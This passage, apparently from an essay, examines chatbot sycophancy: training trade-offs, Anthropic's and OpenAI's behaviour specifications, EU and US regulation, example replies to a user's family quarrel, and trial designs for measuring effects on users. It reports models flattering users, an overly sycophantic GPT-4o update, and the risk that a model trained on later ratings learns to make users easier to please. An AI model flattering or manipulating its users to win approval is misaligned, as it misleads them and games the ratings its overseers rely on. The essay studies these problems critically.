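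Suppose that an approving reply scores 0.2 higher than an equally useful reply without approval when people rate it at once, as in the earlier example, but 0.3 lower when they rate it a month later. If the later rating has weight k in training and the immediate one has the rest, the approving reply's overall advantage is

0.2(1 − k) − 0.3k = 0.2 − 0.5k.

With the same penalty as before (β = 0.1), a chatbot that initially gave each reply half the time would end up approving at these rates:

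| Weight of the later rating | Advantage of the approving reply | How often the chatbot approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 27% |

A small weight on later outcomes would reduce sycophancy in this example, but would not remove it. In practice, many users would never answer the later question, and those who did might blame the chatbot for events it had nothing to do with. It would also be hard to tell which of thirty conversations had made a difference.

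A deeper problem is that the chatbot may also have influenced the later rating. Carroll and colleagues' work implies that a model trained on later ratings might flatter people less but learn to make them easier to please. It may therefore be safer to use later outcomes to check a model than to train it. Developers could instead train on the judgements of people outside the conversation, some of whom would read it from the absent person's point of view. This would cost more than collecting thumbs-up ratings, and the outside raters would have their own values.

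The biggest obstacle may be commercial. Users tend to prefer approval, so a company that trains its chatbot to be less approving could lose users to its competitors, unless rules or customers' expectations hold them to the same standard.

### What companies promise and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mainly explains the character and judgement the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, relies more on principles for action and a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

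| Subject | Anthropic's aims for Claude | OpenAI's aims for its models |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Honesty | Don't deceive people, even with white lies | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Dependence | Encourage only the kinds of reliance that people would endorse on reflection, and care about their other sources of support | Help people to act for themselves; the 2025 version also discouraged emotional reliance |
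| Manipulation | Influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument | Never serve targeted or large-scale manipulation |

The summary of OpenAI's aims for autonomy and honesty comes from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The rule against manipulation is among the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the revision left these principles unchanged.

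Both companies recognise that what a user wants now may differ from what that user would want after reflection. Anthropic also urges caution because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. The documents differ more in how they handle conflicts. Users can explicitly override some of OpenAI's principles, so some protections last only until a user asks to drop them. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a reply broke a rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. One such case is a quarrel that the chatbot has heard about from only one side.

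Models often fall short of these aims. *SpecEval (2025)*, a paper on whether models follow their developers' rules, points out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 revision of its rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Using its own classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

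Companies can also measure improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The company also introduced tests for replies that might encourage emotional reliance. But all these figures measure what models write, so only a study of users can show whether safer replies reduce dependence.

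Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that gradually made the woman less willing to apologise would probably fall outside the ban, because each reply might seem harmless and the harm would be hard to prove.

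American states have concentrated on disclosure and self-harm. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours during a conversation that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, has a similar requirement on suicide and makes companies disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also give users they know are minors regular reminders to take a break.

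Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can prevent deception, but the "computers are social actors" thesis concerns people who already know they are dealing with a machine. The woman knows that her chatbot isn't human, so she would learn nothing from a reminder every three hours. It might interrupt a long conversation, but most of hers are probably shorter than three hours.

### One quarrel, three replies

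Suppose the woman writes for the twentieth evening in a row. Her brother has missed another Sunday visit, and she asks the chatbot to confirm that she is right to stop ringing him. A developer could train it to reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Approving | You have done everything you could, and he has let you down again. You're right to stop ringing him. |
| Neutral | It sounds like a difficult situation. Whether to ring him is up to you. |
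| Challenging | You're being unfair. You haven't asked him why he missed the visit, and you should ring him tomorrow. |

The approving reply would probably please her most that evening. But Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest it would leave her more certain that she was right and less willing to repair the relationship than criticism would. Over several weeks, such replies might also make talking to her brother and friends feel less satisfying, an effect Ibrahim and colleagues found when they compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

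The neutral reply is impartial, but she might read it as permission. It also doesn't take into account that she has asked much the same question on nineteen other evenings. The machine can respect her choice and still give her information that could help her make it.

The challenging reply includes a useful point about her brother's reasons, but in it the chatbot also asserts more than it knows. Her brother may have been bullying her for years, in which case she might be right to stop ringing him.

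A better reply would combine parts of all three. The chatbot could acknowledge that another missed visit must be upsetting, and separate what she knows (he didn't come) from what she has inferred (he doesn't care). It could ask whether she knows why he stayed away, and mention that the question has come up on many evenings but she still hasn't heard his answer. If she felt safe, she could ask him, or talk to a relative who knows them both.

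This reply fits the aims of both companies and most of the duties Alberts and colleagues describe. It still influences her, and it depends on the chatbot remembering earlier conversations. She may also like it less than the approving reply and rate it lower. Its advantage is that it directs her towards evidence the chatbot doesn't have. If her brother turns out to have no good reason, she can still stop ringing him.

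### Paternalism and other people's manners

Someone could object that the woman asked for support, and that improving her relationship with her brother isn't a company's business. The revised Model Spec addresses this concern in passages that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI wants its models to consider how users might respond to new information or a chance to reflect, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may help someone think again before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

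OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the broader reason that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. Anthropic, too, regards moralising and some forms of paternalism as disrespectful.

The objection is strong against a chatbot that keeps giving unwanted advice or refuses to help until the user behaves well, but weaker against one that only declines to flatter, since the user can still do whatever she likes. The chatbot's approval would influence her too, by changing what she believes about the quarrel and what she does next. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to raise an important consideration once, explain it briefly and then help with any lawful choice that does not seriously harm someone else.

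Of Gu and colleagues' proposals, calm assertiveness and explicit norms are the easiest to criticize as paternalistic. Someone may type short commands because she is in a hurry, has a disability that makes typing difficult or is writing in a second language. Correcting her manners would be rude and mistaken. The chatbot can avoid this by accepting bluntness without comment and objecting only to clearly demeaning prompts.

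A related charge is that developers would be teaching the world one culture's manners. The research itself is somewhat one-sided. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 publications about values and social robots in health care, education and homes, all by researchers working in North America or Western Europe. Its list of concerns includes manipulation, dependency, and a robot's potential to set a good example or bring out bad behaviour. Researchers elsewhere might have produced a different list.

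Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that respect can mean obedience in one setting and honest criticism in another, and they respond by appealing to needs that psychologists believe all people share. This only partly solves the problem, because people who share a need for autonomy can still disagree about what satisfies it. The woman may feel most herself when looking after her mother, and a chatbot that treated her sense of duty as a lack of freedom would be imposing its developer's values. Yun and colleagues found errors towards self-direction and away from tradition, which suggests that this is a real risk.

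Developers could let users choose how formal, direct or warm a chatbot should be, while keeping a few fixed rules against deception and manipulation. They should also test the defaults separately in different countries. Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, but Japanese participants did not, so a feature designed to stop people from carrying their treatment of AI over to other people might be useful in the United States but pointless in Japan. Even with adjustable settings, developers would still have to make value judgements, such as whether to allow or refuse a family's request that its chatbot remind only the daughters of their caring duties.

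### Testing for changes in users

Most tests before release examine a model's replies, because these are easy to collect. A developer can send a model descriptions of thousands of invented quarrels and count how often it approves without good reason, guesses at an absent person's motives or discourages contact with friends. The test should include long conversations, because chatbots can drift towards their users' opinions during them. It should also include cases where the user is clearly in the right, because otherwise a model could pass by criticising everyone.

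A model that passes could then go to volunteers in a randomised trial lasting at least a month. One group would use the new model, another the current one, and a third no AI at all. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing models tuned for deference with models that are humble about what they know and refuse to be subservient, and tracking how users' expectations and conduct change. To find out more than whether people liked the model, researchers could measure:

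- moral judgements about cases that nobody had discussed with it
- how participants described themselves, and how friends or relatives described them
- how they treated a stranger in a task involving real money
- the same outcomes a month after they stopped using it.

The developer should preregister the trial, including which changes would delay the release. Independent researchers should analyse the data, because the developer profits from a favourable result.

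The size of the trial limits how small an effect it can detect. The table gives the smallest effect that a simple two-group comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| People in each group | Smallest effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 |
| 6,400 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 |

A trial before release could realistically find effects of about 0.1. To find smaller ones, a company could release the new model gradually, choose at random which users get it first and survey both groups for several months. With enough volunteers, it could detect changes far too small for any individual to notice. The company would also need to check whether the model made people more likely to leave the study.

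A gradual release only lets the company compare one model with another, so it would still need some volunteers to stop using AI for a while, as Zhao and colleagues' participants did. Some would cheat, and people willing to give up their chatbot may differ from those who are most attached to it.

These studies would also create a detailed record of what people value and what changes their minds, which a manipulative company would want. People should be able to decline to take part without losing access to the chatbot, and researchers should keep participants' answers away from the teams that train and sell the model. If the study asked the woman's brother whether she had become more patient, he would need the same protection, and the chatbot should not reveal his answers in her next conversation.
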